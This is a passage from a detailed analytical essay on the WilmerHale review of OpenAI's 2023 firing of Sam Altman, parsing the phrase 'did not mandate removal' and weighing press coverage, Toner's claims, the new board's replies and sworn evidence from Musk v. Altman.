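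Mowshowitz took the lack of confidentiality as a sign that the committee did not want to find wrongdoing, and concluded that the investigation was probably not real. That conclusion goes too far on the word of one anonymous witness, particularly as Toner and McCauley had seriously criticized Altman to the lawyers. But if the witness was right, the lack of confidentiality affects the finding about Altman's conduct more than the findings about the prior Board's motives, because the departed directors could explain their reasons without risking their jobs.

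News outlets reported the finding in stronger terms. The Japan Times (2024) stayed fairly close to the text, writing that the inquiry had cleared Altman of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) dropped the qualification and reported that the investigation "found no wrongdoing". The Information wrote that, according to the board, the investigation had "exonerated" him. OpenAI's post used neither expression. Fortune took the summary to mean that the board should not have fired Altman, which OpenAI did not write either.

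### What Taylor added on the press call

Taylor and Altman held a short video call with reporters that day. According to the Washington Post passage, they sat side by side while Taylor explained the review. Taylor had heard WilmerHale's briefings, so his remarks are useful evidence of what the lawyers had told the committee. But he chaired the board that had just endorsed Altman, and several of his remarks went beyond the written summary.

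Taylor's most important addition to the summary was about the former directors. He told reporters that the review had "concluded that the board acted in good faith", according to O'Brien and Hadero. In corporate law, directors act in good faith when they honestly try to serve the organisation, even if they make a bad decision. The summary doesn't use that phrase. The closest it comes is the finding that the board "believed at the time" that its actions would help. If Taylor reported WilmerHale's conclusion correctly, the firm had rejected the idea that the directors were pursuing a grudge or a private interest. But he may have been putting the written finding into his own words.

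Taylor also described a "significant" breakdown in trust between the prior board and "Sam and Greg". In its summary, OpenAI omitted the word "significant" and mentioned a loss of trust only with Altman. Taylor's statement was the closest OpenAI came that day to explaining why Brockman had lost his board seat, but Taylor gave no example of anything Brockman had done.

At another point Taylor called the matter "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). "Simply" suggests that nothing more serious lay behind the breakdown. The written findings do not go that far. They attribute the firing to a loss of trust but do not explain what caused that loss.

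The largest departure from the summary's text appears in the Post, which wrote that Taylor had explained how the review "found no evidence of financial or safety wrongdoing at the company". WilmerHale would have had to examine OpenAI's finances and safety practices to reach that conclusion, whereas the written finding required it only to establish what had motivated the directors. O'Brien and Hadero quoted Taylor using the summary's narrower language, that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The broader claim could therefore be the Post's paraphrase, and it is not safe to treat it as a finding.

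Taylor also made remarks as chair that he did not attribute to the review. He said OpenAI would keep its nonprofit structure and that the directors' duties were "to the mission, first and foremost". He also told reporters that the board had more work to do on governance and would keep adding members.

Altman thanked Taylor, Summers and WilmerHale for "such a thorough investigation" and complained about people "with an agenda" who had leaked information. He also apologised for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care". He did not name the director, but Semafor noted that he had fallen out with Toner. OpenAI did not mention the dispute in the summary.

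## What "did not mandate removal" does and does not establish

WilmerHale's last two conclusions address whether the prior Board could lawfully dismiss Altman and whether it had to. They do not address whether he deserved to be dismissed, which many people cared about more. Most of the disagreement over the wording comes from people reading an answer to that question into it.

### Required, permitted or forbidden

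An act is forbidden if the rules exclude it, and required if the rules exclude every alternative. Anything the rules do not forbid is permitted. A required act is therefore also permitted. For example, a driver who must stop at a red light is permitted to stop there. Philosophers usually call an act optional if it is permitted but not required.

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, expresses this with two operators. O(x) means that x is required and P(x) means that x is permitted. An act is required exactly when leaving it undone is not permitted:

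O(x) = not P(not x)

OpenAI wrote that the prior Board "acted within its broad discretion to terminate Mr. Altman", which means that dismissing him was permitted, or P(dismiss). It also wrote that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which means that dismissing him was not obligatory, or not O(dismiss). By the definition above, keeping him was therefore also permitted, or P(keep).

This result was convenient for the new board, which could endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman without calling the 17 November decision to fire him unlawful.

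A board with discretion to dismiss a CEO is also free to keep him. If WilmerHale applied the same rules to both conclusions, its finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" follows from its finding that the board had discretion to fire him, and adds nothing. If it does add something, WilmerHale must have used another standard to decide what his conduct "mandated", and OpenAI did not name one.

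### How much freedom a board has

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit whose directors fired Altman, is a Delaware corporation. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places a corporation's business under the direction of its board unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. The board's authority includes choosing the chief executive. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018) describes a case in which stockholders tried to remove a chief executive and the court held that only the board could do so. That company's bylaws let the board remove officers "with or without cause", as OpenAI's 2016 bylaws did.

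A Delaware board often does not have to warn the person it removes either. The law firm Potter Anderson's note *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp* describes a 2014 ruling on a chief executive who complained that his board had not warned him that it planned to dismiss him. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the complaint because the directors had acted at a regular board meeting, which requires no notice.

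The fullest recent treatment is *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), an April 2026 ruling on Market Basket, a New England chain of ninety grocery stores. Three independent directors had suspended and then dismissed Arthur Demoulas, who had run the company profitably for nearly two decades but resisted the board's oversight. Demoulas argued that the directors had acted in bad faith, but Laster ruled for them under the business judgment rule.

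Under this rule, a court presumes that directors acted with care, in good faith and without a personal stake. Demoulas had to prove otherwise for at least two of the three. If a challenger fails, the court asks only whether the decision was "one logical approach to advancing the corporation's objectives". Laster quotes an earlier ruling that calls this "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates".

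Demoulas also objected that the directors had relied on hearsay and should have investigated before suspending him. Laster answered that the rules of evidence do not apply in business settings, and that how much a board needs to know before it acts "is itself a business judgment". So OpenAI's prior Board could skip a "full inquiry" and still stay within its discretion.

The ruling came two years after WilmerHale finished its work, but it applies principles from much older cases. It also concerns a company with shareholders, whereas OpenAI's directors owed their duties to a charity. A court would have asked whether the directors were honestly trying to serve the charity's mission.

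Because this freedom is so wide, the finding that the prior Board acted within it is weak evidence about Altman. A board can lawfully dismiss an excellent chief executive if its directors honestly and rationally believe the company would do better without them.

WilmerHale's finding on the prior Board's authority is more useful to OpenAI's former directors. The Market Basket board spent years trying to work with Demoulas, gave him a written list of its concerns and had a former acting US attorney lead an investigation before it dismissed him. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, calls that record critical to the Market Basket directors' success. OpenAI's prior Board had a much weaker record. WilmerHale listed the Board's shortcuts and still concluded that it had acted within its authority.

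The conclusion also rules out some explanations that would discredit the directors. Directors who deliberately pursue something other than the company's interests, such as revenge, act in bad faith and lose the rule's protection. They can also get into trouble by deceiving a fellow director. The finding on discretion therefore fits Taylor's remark to reporters that the prior Board had acted in good faith.

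WilmerHale's view of the formalities is less clear. Delaware courts have long held that decisions at a special board meeting can be challenged if a director did not get proper notice. Brockman was not on the call at which Sutskever told Altman he was fired. Under the 2016 bylaws, though, the four directors could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board in writing beforehand and then acted as a board of four. OpenAI did not explain which procedure they used.

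### What could make a dismissal obligatory

Since removal was legally optional in almost any circumstances, the meaning of "did not mandate" depends on what the lawyers thought could mandate it.

In the most literal sense, a legal order would mandate removal. A court can bar someone from serving as an officer of certain companies, and a company subject to that order must comply. Nobody has reported such an order against Altman. If WilmerHale meant this, its finding would also be true of nearly every chief executive in the United States, including many who should be removed.

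A contract is not much more likely to have required removal. Executives' employment contracts often define "cause" for dismissal, typically as fraud or a serious breach of duty, but such a clause usually permits the company to dismiss an executive on worse terms without requiring it to do so. An agreement with an investor or lender could in principle require an executive's departure, but OpenAI has mentioned no such agreement.

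The directors' fiduciary duties are a better candidate. Under the older rulings that Laster cites, directors can act in bad faith through a "conscious disregard for one's responsibilities". Directors who knew that their chief executive was stealing from the company and did nothing would fit that description. But the duty is to respond, and a board can usually do that in several ways, such as suspending the executive, taking away some powers, or appointing someone to supervise. Removal is mandatory only if no honest director could think that anything less would be enough, and very little conduct meets that test.

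WilmerHale may instead have used its own judgment of what a sensible board would do. That would make the finding more favourable to Altman, because a sensible board expects more of a chief executive than the law does. It would also explain why OpenAI reported this conclusion separately from the one about discretion, though the simpler explanation is that the Special Committee had to decide whether to endorse Altman's return and wanted its lawyers to confirm that it was free to do so.

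Under any of these standards, the answer also depends on which facts the lawyers established. If two witnesses contradicted each other about what Altman had said and WilmerHale could not tell who was right, it could not treat the worse version as conduct that mandated removal. Its finding could therefore mean either that the evidence cleared him or that it was inconclusive.

### Four invented chief executives

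Take four fictional chief executives whose boards can dismiss them at will.

- Adler has done nothing wrong. An executive with a grudge misquoted her to two directors, and the board no longer believes what she says.
- Birch is careless. He sends the board figures late and twice forgot to mention a product launch, but he was not trying to hide anything.
- Castro has misled her board several times. She told the directors that a supplier had signed a contract when she knew it had not, and gave them false accounts of two other deals.
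- Dorn invented revenue to raise money from investors.

All four boards may dismiss their chief executive. Whether they must do so depends on the standard.

| Executive | Does the board's legal duty require dismissal? | Would a strict adviser on honesty require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adler, blameless but distrusted | No | No |
| Birch, careless | No | No |
| Castro, repeatedly misled the board | Probably not | Yes |
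| Dorn, defrauded investors | Almost certainly | Yes |

If "mandate" refers to a legal duty, "his conduct did not mandate removal" is true of Adler and Birch, and probably of Castro. A law firm could write the same sentence about a woman who had been slandered and one who had lied to her board for a year. By the stricter standard, the statement is true only of Adler and Birch.

How much a reader learns from the finding depends on which kinds of executive it rules out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader initially gives a 40% chance that a chief executive is like Adler, 30% for Birch, 25% for Castro and 5% for Dorn. If the finding rules out only Dorn, the chances for the other three become 42%, 32% and 26%, and the reader has learned almost nothing about whether the executive lied to the board. If it also rules out Castro, the chances become 57% for Adler and 43% for Birch, and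 the reader has learned a great deal. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that the lawyers would have insisted on dismissing someone like Castro, the chance that the executive is like Castro falls to 15%.

If nobody discovered the revenue Dorn invented, his board might still dismiss him for being rude to its members. A law firm that looked only into that decision could then truthfully report that nothing it had found mandated his removal.

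The other findings do not distinguish the first three cases either, since Adler's, Birch's and Castro's boards could all describe a "breakdown in trust". The dispute about Altman is also largely about that part of the range. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer cited testimony that Altman was dishonest, while Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

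### Honest reasons and true ones

WilmerHale's finding that the 17 November statement "accurately recounted" the prior Board's rationales is similarly limited. It shows that the directors were sincere but doesn't show that they were right. Adler's board could be just as sincere in accusing her of a lack of candour.

Sincerity is itself a question of fact. Laster quotes a Victorian English judge who held that a person's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". Courts infer a person's state of mind from their actions and the circumstances.

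The Market Basket ruling shows that a court can uphold a decision by directors without finding that the belief behind it was true. The three directors kept a colleague, Bill Shea, out of their deliberations because they believed he would pass information to Demoulas. Laster wrote that they "may have been wrong", but that their belief was sincere and rational and that this was enough.

Sincerity and truth are still somewhat connected, because a judge may doubt that directors really believed something if all the evidence was against it. WilmerHale accepted that the prior Board had given its real reasons, so the accusation of a lack of candour was probably not absurd on the evidence the directors had.

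The finding about OpenAI's statements to investors also concerns only the directors' motives, and it would be true even if they had never checked those statements.

Journalists reported this part of the summary in several ways, some substantially different. Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) wrote that the lawyers had found no malfeasance or financial impropriety "behind the firing". Axios added the word "malfeasance", but "behind" limited the claim to the prior Board's motives. The Washington Post went further in a passage that Mowshowitz quoted, reporting that, according to OpenAI, the firm "did not find any problems" with product safety, finances or statements to investors. That would be true even if WilmerHale had never looked for any, but most readers would assume that it had.

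The Financial Times reportedly published the strongest claim about investors. *Sam Altman Resumes Position on OpenAI Board*, an account of the newspaper's story by the trade news site PYMNTS, reports Taylor as saying that the review had found no evidence that Altman misled investors. OpenAI's text contains no such finding. PYMNTS quotes Taylor directly on the breakdown in trust but only paraphrases him on investors, so the stronger wording may have come from a journalist.

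If Taylor made the claim, its value depends on whether the lawyers had examined what OpenAI told its investors. He also had a strong reason to be reassuring, because the Securities and Exchange Commission was reportedly investigating those statements.

### Exoneration, honesty and faint praise

The Information reported that, according to OpenAI's board, the investigation had "exonerated" Altman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) had an equally sweeping headline, but its first sentence corrected it. Even Mowshowitz, who doubted that the investigation was real, summed it up as "finding no wrongdoing anywhere". Nilsson (2024), in the legal news service Law360's *OpenAI Details WilmerHale Report As Altman Rejoins Board*, wrote simply that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

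There is a reasonable case that the review exonerated Altman. WilmerHale read internal documents and spoke to people who had accused him. The new board then heard the results and gave him back his seat. Taylor and Summers would have put their reputations at serious risk by endorsing him if their own lawyers had caught him in a major deception.

But that case rests on the new board's behaviour, and the board had other reasons to keep Altman, including the likelihood of another staff revolt. The Information supported its claim with the quotation "his conduct did not mandate removal", which does not show that Altman was exonerated. To exonerate someone is to clear them of an accusation, and OpenAI did not name an accusation in the summary or report that WilmerHale had rejected one.

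At Market Basket, by contrast, the investigators addressed specific allegations. They found that Demoulas had refused to follow the board's directions and had probably supported plans for a disruptive walkout, according to Goodwin. Laster wrote that the inquiry "did not exonerate him". Yet the directors tried mediation before dismissing him, and then did so without cause. They evidently did not think the findings required them to dismiss him. A lawyer could have written that Demoulas's conduct "did not mandate removal" even though the investigators had found serious fault with him.

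At least in OpenAI's account, WilmerHale expressed no view on whether firing Altman was wise. Fortune nevertheless concluded that the prior Board should not have fired him, and PYMNTS similarly wrote that the review had found no evidence that he should have been fired. The findings about the board's haste give this reading some support, because a board that had heard Altman's side might have kept him. But that criticism is of how the directors acted, and they could have made the right decision carelessly. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal also doesn't mean that removing him was wrong. The finding that the board acted within its discretion doesn't show that the firing was right either, since directors are free to make lawful decisions that turn out badly.

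A more careful argument for Altman's honesty has circulated in online forums. It holds that lying to the board would mandate a chief executive's removal, that WilmerHale found Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, and that WilmerHale therefore did not find that he had lied to the board. The argument is valid, and its first premise is attractive. A board depends on its chief executive for much of what it knows, and OpenAI's directors were supposed to hold the company to a charitable mission. Many directors would think a proven lie about something important requires removal. Someone who holds this view would group Castro with Dorn.

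The first premise is an opinion about how boards should behave, not a rule of Delaware law. A board might keep an executive who had lied to it if the lie was minor, the company had no good replacement, or the staff would leave.

Market Basket is again a partial parallel. An earlier board fired Demoulas in 2014, citing his failure to provide it with information, and he later admitted under oath that he had not given the directors what they asked for. After employees walked out and customers boycotted the company, he and his sisters bought out the rival branch of the family, and he returned as chief executive with a new board's support. The new board evidently did not think the earlier complaint disqualified him, though the company had changed hands and the complaint was about withholding information rather than lying.

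The argument therefore gives some reason to think WilmerHale did not establish a series of grave lies, because most lawyers would hesitate to describe those so mildly. It gives much less reason to think Altman never misled a director, and former directors, including Toner, have since accused him of doing so.

In *An OA update*, Gwern Branwen took the phrase as faint praise. One hopes a chief executive can do better than avoid conduct that requires dismissal. Most parents would be uneasy if a school wrote of a teacher that "her conduct did not require us to dismiss her." People usually make the strongest favourable statement they honestly can, and OpenAI had good reason to publish one. If WilmerHale had concluded that Altman was truthful with the board, OpenAI could have included that in the summary.

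This reading assumes that OpenAI and its lawyers chose the wording as an ordinary speaker would. Lawyers often say less than they believe, because a broad statement is easier to attack. Musk had sued OpenAI about a week earlier, and a declaration that Altman had always been truthful would have given his lawyers a claim to disprove. It would also have publicly faulted the former directors, who could have responded. The narrow wording avoided both problems, regardless of what WilmerHale had told the committee about Altman's honesty.

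## Spring 2024: the former directors' accounts and the new board's replies

Toner and McCauley responded to the summary with a joint statement on the day OpenAI published it. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Reinstates Sam Altman To Board Of Directors* took the statement from the Associated Press. They said they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI "accountable to the mission", and they repeated what they had told WilmerHale about deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight. They did not name Altman, give an example or dispute any finding.

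Toner had said little in public since November. She had been advised to keep quiet during the investigation, according to Bilawal Sidhu, who later interviewed her for The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024).

### Murati's denial

Just before the summary came out, The New York Times reported that Murati had played a "pivotal role" in the firing (described in The Decoder, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved*, 2024). The newspaper's unnamed sources said Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had taken her concerns to the board. They said she had described him as manipulative and accused him of undermining colleagues who challenged him.

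Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) quotes Murati calling this an effort by the previous board to "scapegoat me with anonymous and misleading claims". She told staff that she had "fought the actions aggressively" and had worked to bring Altman back. But she also wrote that the board had asked her for feedback on Altman, and that she had told the directors what she had already told him.

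Murati denied supporting the dismissal, but she did not deny criticising Altman to the board. She was still working for him when she wrote this, and he had praised her to reporters on 8 March, which gave her good reason to play down whatever she had told the directors. If the newspaper's sources were former directors, as she believed, they had reason to play up her complaints, because criticism from a senior executive would make their decision look better founded.

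### Toner's claims

The former directors gave more detail in late May. On 26 May The Economist published an article by Toner and McCauley, who stood by the dismissal and complained that OpenAI had not released WilmerHale's report to employees, the press or the public. Two days later TED released Sidhu's interview with Toner, recorded a few weeks earlier according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024).

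In the interview, Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and, in some cases, been "outright lying to the board". TED gave a transcript of her account to the newsletter Transformer, which published it in *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.

Her first example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said the board had received no advance notice and had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She presumably meant the outside directors, since Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board and almost certainly knew about the product from their jobs at OpenAI. OpenAI did not mention the launch in the summary.

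Taylor and Summers addressed the launch in a reply that The Economist published on 30 May. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* also reports their argument that nobody could have foreseen its commercial success. These points do not contradict Toner's claim that Altman failed to report the launch, but they help explain why he might not have thought it worth reporting, so the omission alone is weak evidence of deception.

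Toner's second example was potentially more serious. Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which the company had set up in late 2021 to invest in AI companies. Toner said he had not told the board this, while "constantly" claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had described his ownership as a temporary arrangement to get the fund running quickly, which does not address whether he disclosed it to the board.

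WilmerHale could probably have checked this claim, since a disclosure to the board would normally appear in minutes or emails. In its summary, OpenAI did not mention the fund, and it neither confirmed nor denied Toner's complaint about what Altman had told the directors about his own interests. It did report that concerns about "OpenAI's finances" had not led to the firing, but that phrase would have to be stretched to cover even the fund.

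Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that the directors therefore could not know how well the processes were working or what might need to change. She did not identify a process, a date or a false statement, so outsiders could not check the claim. The summary does not mention the claim directly, and whether the finding about "product safety or security" amounts to a denial depends on what that phrase covers.

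Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's long-term safety team, partly supported her account when he left in May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." His statement suggests that the directors had reason to ask about safety processes, but not that Altman gave them misleading answers.

Toner also said that Altman lied to other directors to try to force her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic. She thought the press had overplayed this episode. It happened in late October 2023, when the directors were already "talking pretty seriously" about firing him, so it could have strengthened their case but could not have prompted those discussions. In the summary, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied her claim.

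Toner described conversations, mostly in October, with two executives she did not name. The executives said they could not trust Altman, used the phrase "psychological abuse" and said he was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence. They also sent the directors screenshots and other documents. In The Economist, Toner and McCauley wrote that senior leaders believed Altman had cultivated "a toxic culture of lying".

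The summary partly supports Toner's claim that executives had complained. According to OpenAI, people had brought management issues to the prior Board, and the directors expected the firing to ease "internal management challenges". OpenAI did not report whether WilmerHale found the complaints to be true. Toner said the executives had since tried to "minimize what they told us". Transformer took this as a reference to Murati, whose statement in March fits the description.

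Toner heard first-hand what Altman told her and what the executives said about him, but she did not witness how he had treated them. The screenshots, which may have been the ones in Sutskever's memo, might have settled some questions about that treatment.

Her claims about Altman's earlier career were weaker, because she took them from press reports. She said Y Combinator had fired him, but Paul Graham, a co-founder of the incubator, had told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "fired" was the wrong word.

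### Why the directors kept it secret

Toner also answered some of WilmerHale's criticisms of the prior board's process. She agreed that the directors had told almost nobody except their lawyers about their plans. They expected Altman to "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board if he found out, and feared he would stop them before they could vote.

She said the directors had discussed the decision intensively for several weeks, after earlier attempts to improve how the board worked. This fits WilmerHale's finding of "an abridged timeframe" if the firm meant the last few days, but less easily if it meant the whole deliberation.

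Toner said that Altman could always offer an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any single incident. So he had probably answered some of the directors' concerns before November, though they never put the whole case to him. That weakens the criticism that they did not hear his side, but only for the older incidents. The executives' complaints were new, and Toner did not describe asking him about them.

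The dispute was hard to resolve in public because the directors had acted on a pattern, but Toner said she could share only some of the examples. An outsider could reasonably find each of those examples minor or unproven and still wonder what the undisclosed ones would have added.

### What the new board replied

TED sent Altman a transcript and invited him to respond. Taylor responded instead, and Sidhu read his statement at the end of the episode. Taylor said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He again listed the four concerns that WilmerHale had ruled out as reasons for the firing, and added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

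Transformer pointed out that Taylor had not addressed Toner's specific claims. He had only a couple of hours to respond, which may explain why. But none of the findings he cited covered what Altman had told the board, so they did not answer most of her claims.

The staff letter does not refute Toner's claims either. It shows that employees wanted Altman back, but Toner said that people who distrusted him might have signed because they believed the company would otherwise collapse, expected to make a lot of money from a coming share sale, or feared retaliation. The first two reasons fit what was publicly known about the crisis. The third depends largely on her word, though Hetzner reports that former employees had a reason to stay silent, because OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity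 and that he had not known about the provision.

Taylor and Summers made a fuller case in The Economist two days later. In several places they went further than the summary.

| Subject | The summary | Taylor and Summers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" | According to the findings, it was wrong to think that "any kind of AI safety concern" had made it necessary to replace Altman |
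| Scope of the review | WilmerHale "evaluated" issues that OpenAI did not list | WilmerHale's review had "thoroughly examined" the issues Toner was revisiting |
| Altman's candour | No finding | The two men had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" |

They broadened "product safety" to "any kind of AI safety concern". They also turned a finding about why the directors acted into one about whether a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and as evidence they quoted a sentence from the summary that addresses only the directors' motives.

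They may have been combining it with WilmerHale's last finding. If nothing the firm knew about Altman's conduct mandated his removal, then no safety problem it knew about did either. That inference is fair but establishes little, because a board is rarely obliged to dismiss anyone. Taylor and Summers had also heard WilmerHale's briefings, so they may have known of stronger safety findings that OpenAI never published.

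The same applies to their claim that WilmerHale had thoroughly examined the issues. If those issues included the startup fund and the safety processes, the firm had looked into some of Toner's most serious allegations. But the two men did not report what the firm had concluded about them.

The new directors based their praise for Altman's openness on their own experience over six months of "nearly daily contact with the company" (quoted in Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, Reuters). That experience is relevant to whether he should remain chief executive. It is much weaker evidence about how he treated the prior Board, because a chief executive who has just lost his job over candour has good reason to be open with the next directors. They would also struggle to notice anything he had successfully withheld.

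Taylor also had a business connection to OpenAI. His start-up, Sierra, runs chatbots that rely partly on OpenAI's technology, according to O'Brien and Hadero. His account of the review may still be accurate, but this connection is another reason to want WilmerHale's own account.

### Safety or trust?

The main disagreement is over Toner's claim about safety processes. Suppose an airline's chief executive tells the board that engineers inspect every plane weekly, when they do so monthly. Two directors find out and vote to dismiss him. One thinks monthly inspections are adequate and objects only to the false report. If an investigator asked whether safety concerns had led to her vote, she could honestly answer no. The other votes for dismissal because he can no longer tell whether the planes are safe, so he could honestly answer yes, even if he knew of no defect.

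Toner's account contains both kinds of objection. She said the directors could not believe what Altman told them, which is a concern about trust. She also said his inaccurate information had kept the board from knowing whether the safety processes worked, which sounds more like the second director's objection.

Toner's account and the summary can both be true if "concerns regarding product safety" means a belief that a particular product was dangerous. She never claimed that the board had fired Altman over a dangerous product. In November 2023 she denied wanting to slow OpenAI's work (Fortune, 2023). People familiar with the old board's thinking told Axios that the board was concerned about Altman, not the company's technology.

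The directors' behaviour during the crisis also gives this reading some support. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors agreed to Altman's return because they saw no safety problem serious enough to justify letting the company dissolve. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since most of the staff had threatened to move to Microsoft, where they could have continued the same work under less oversight.

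The accounts conflict if "product safety" includes doubts about whether a company's safety checks work. Toner said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about those checks, that this helped destroy their trust in him, and that they fired him because they no longer trusted him. Their decision would then have arisen partly from a safety concern. OpenAI wrote in the summary that the decision was "instead" a consequence of lost trust, as if safety and trust were alternatives.

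An investigator could have asked each director whether they would still have voted to dismiss Altman if he had been unreliable about everything except safety. Toner's other examples suggest that she might still have voted to dismiss him. The four directors might have answered differently from one another, and OpenAI published none of their individual reasons.

WilmerHale probably meant "product safety" in the narrower sense. The firm had interviewed Toner and McCauley, and it accepted the 17 November statement, in which the prior Board complained about Altman's candour. If Toner told the lawyers what she later told Sidhu, they could easily have treated the misreported safety processes as part of that complaint. They are less likely to have heard her describe the problem and concluded that it played no part in her vote. But in that narrower sense, the sentence Taylor and Summers quoted does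 not support their claim about "any kind of AI safety concern".

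## 2025 and 2026: sworn evidence from Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its largest early donor, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, accusing them of betraying its charitable mission. He added Microsoft as a defendant that November. The firing became relevant to the case because the directors who dismissed Altman over his candour might have seen evidence that he hid things from the nonprofit.

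By the eve of the trial in April 2026, Musk had cut his 26 claims to two, according to Fortune (2026). He wanted up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm and asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. Musk also ran a competitor, xAI, so he had commercial as well as legal reasons to discredit Altman. But because of the lawsuit, former directors and executives had to answer questions under oath about events that OpenAI had only summarised.

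### The fight over documents

Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge who settled pretrial disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to give Musk documents about the firing. He agreed that they were relevant to Musk's fraud and charitable trust claims (Eslinger, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, 2025). He also granted Musk's request for evidence on Altman's and Brockman's alleged conflicts of interest (MLex, *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*, 2025).

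A second dispute concerned the memo criticizing Brockman that Sutskever had sent to the directors. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked about it at Sutskever's pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. Sutskever said that "various lawyers" had a copy, but his lawyer told him not to reveal what he had learned from his lawyers about who else had one. She argued that Musk's side had never requested the memo.

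Hixson ordered Sutskever to produce the memo, and Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the presiding judge, upheld that order the same month. According to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025), she wrote that the board had reviewed the memo before it fired Altman. The directors had therefore seen written criticism of Brockman when they removed him as chair. That makes it less likely that they removed him only because he was close to Altman, and it makes the absence of any finding about him in the summary more noticeable.

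No known ruling addresses whether OpenAI had to produce WilmerHale's own papers, such as its interview notes or its briefings to the Special Committee. The closest known filing is a motion about what the jury could hear, in which Musk complained that OpenAI had been selective in what it disclosed and what it withheld as privileged.

### A trial without the review

Musk filed that motion in February 2026, asking the judge to keep WilmerHale's investigation from the jury. He argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting how far his side could examine the review's scope and independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). He also argued that jurors might defer to a prominent law firm's reputation.

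Courts generally do not let a party rely on its lawyers' conclusions while withholding the work behind them. OpenAI could have answered Musk's complaint by disclosing more of the review file, but that would have put its privilege at some risk.

*Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) granted most of the motion. Witnesses could testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but defence witnesses could not testify that "a prominent law firm conducted an independent investigation" on which OpenAI had relied. Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that evidence about the investigation's scope or nature would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also saw no basis for admitting the press release that announced the results. *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) therefore described the outcome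 fairly.

The judge did not find that WilmerHale had been biased or careless. Her ruling also disadvantaged Altman, because jurors would hear the former directors' accusations without learning that, according to OpenAI, a law firm had concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

It also left little room for questions about the review. Taylor was one of the witnesses, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and he could have explained what WilmerHale told the committee. DW reported only his testimony about a takeover offer from a consortium led by xAI.

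### Sutskever's 52 pages

Sutskever's deposition gives the most detailed public account of the evidence the directors had when they voted. After he discussed his concerns with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, at least one of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He therefore wrote the memo to document a case he had already made, not to weigh both sides.

Sutskever opened the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He answered "Termination" when asked what action he had thought appropriate. He had not sent Altman the memo because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

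OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the allegations and asked where each had come from.

| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | Someone who could have helped to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Lightcap | Lightcap |
| Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's view on a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati | Kwon |
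| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, against each other | Murati | Amodei |
| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati gave him feedback | Screenshots, at least some of them from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how he would run the company | Partly Sutskever's own dealings with Altman | Pachocki |

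Sutskever had not spoken to Lightcap, Kwon or Yoon. He also had not asked Brockman before repeating what Murati told him about how Brockman had left an earlier employer. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me."

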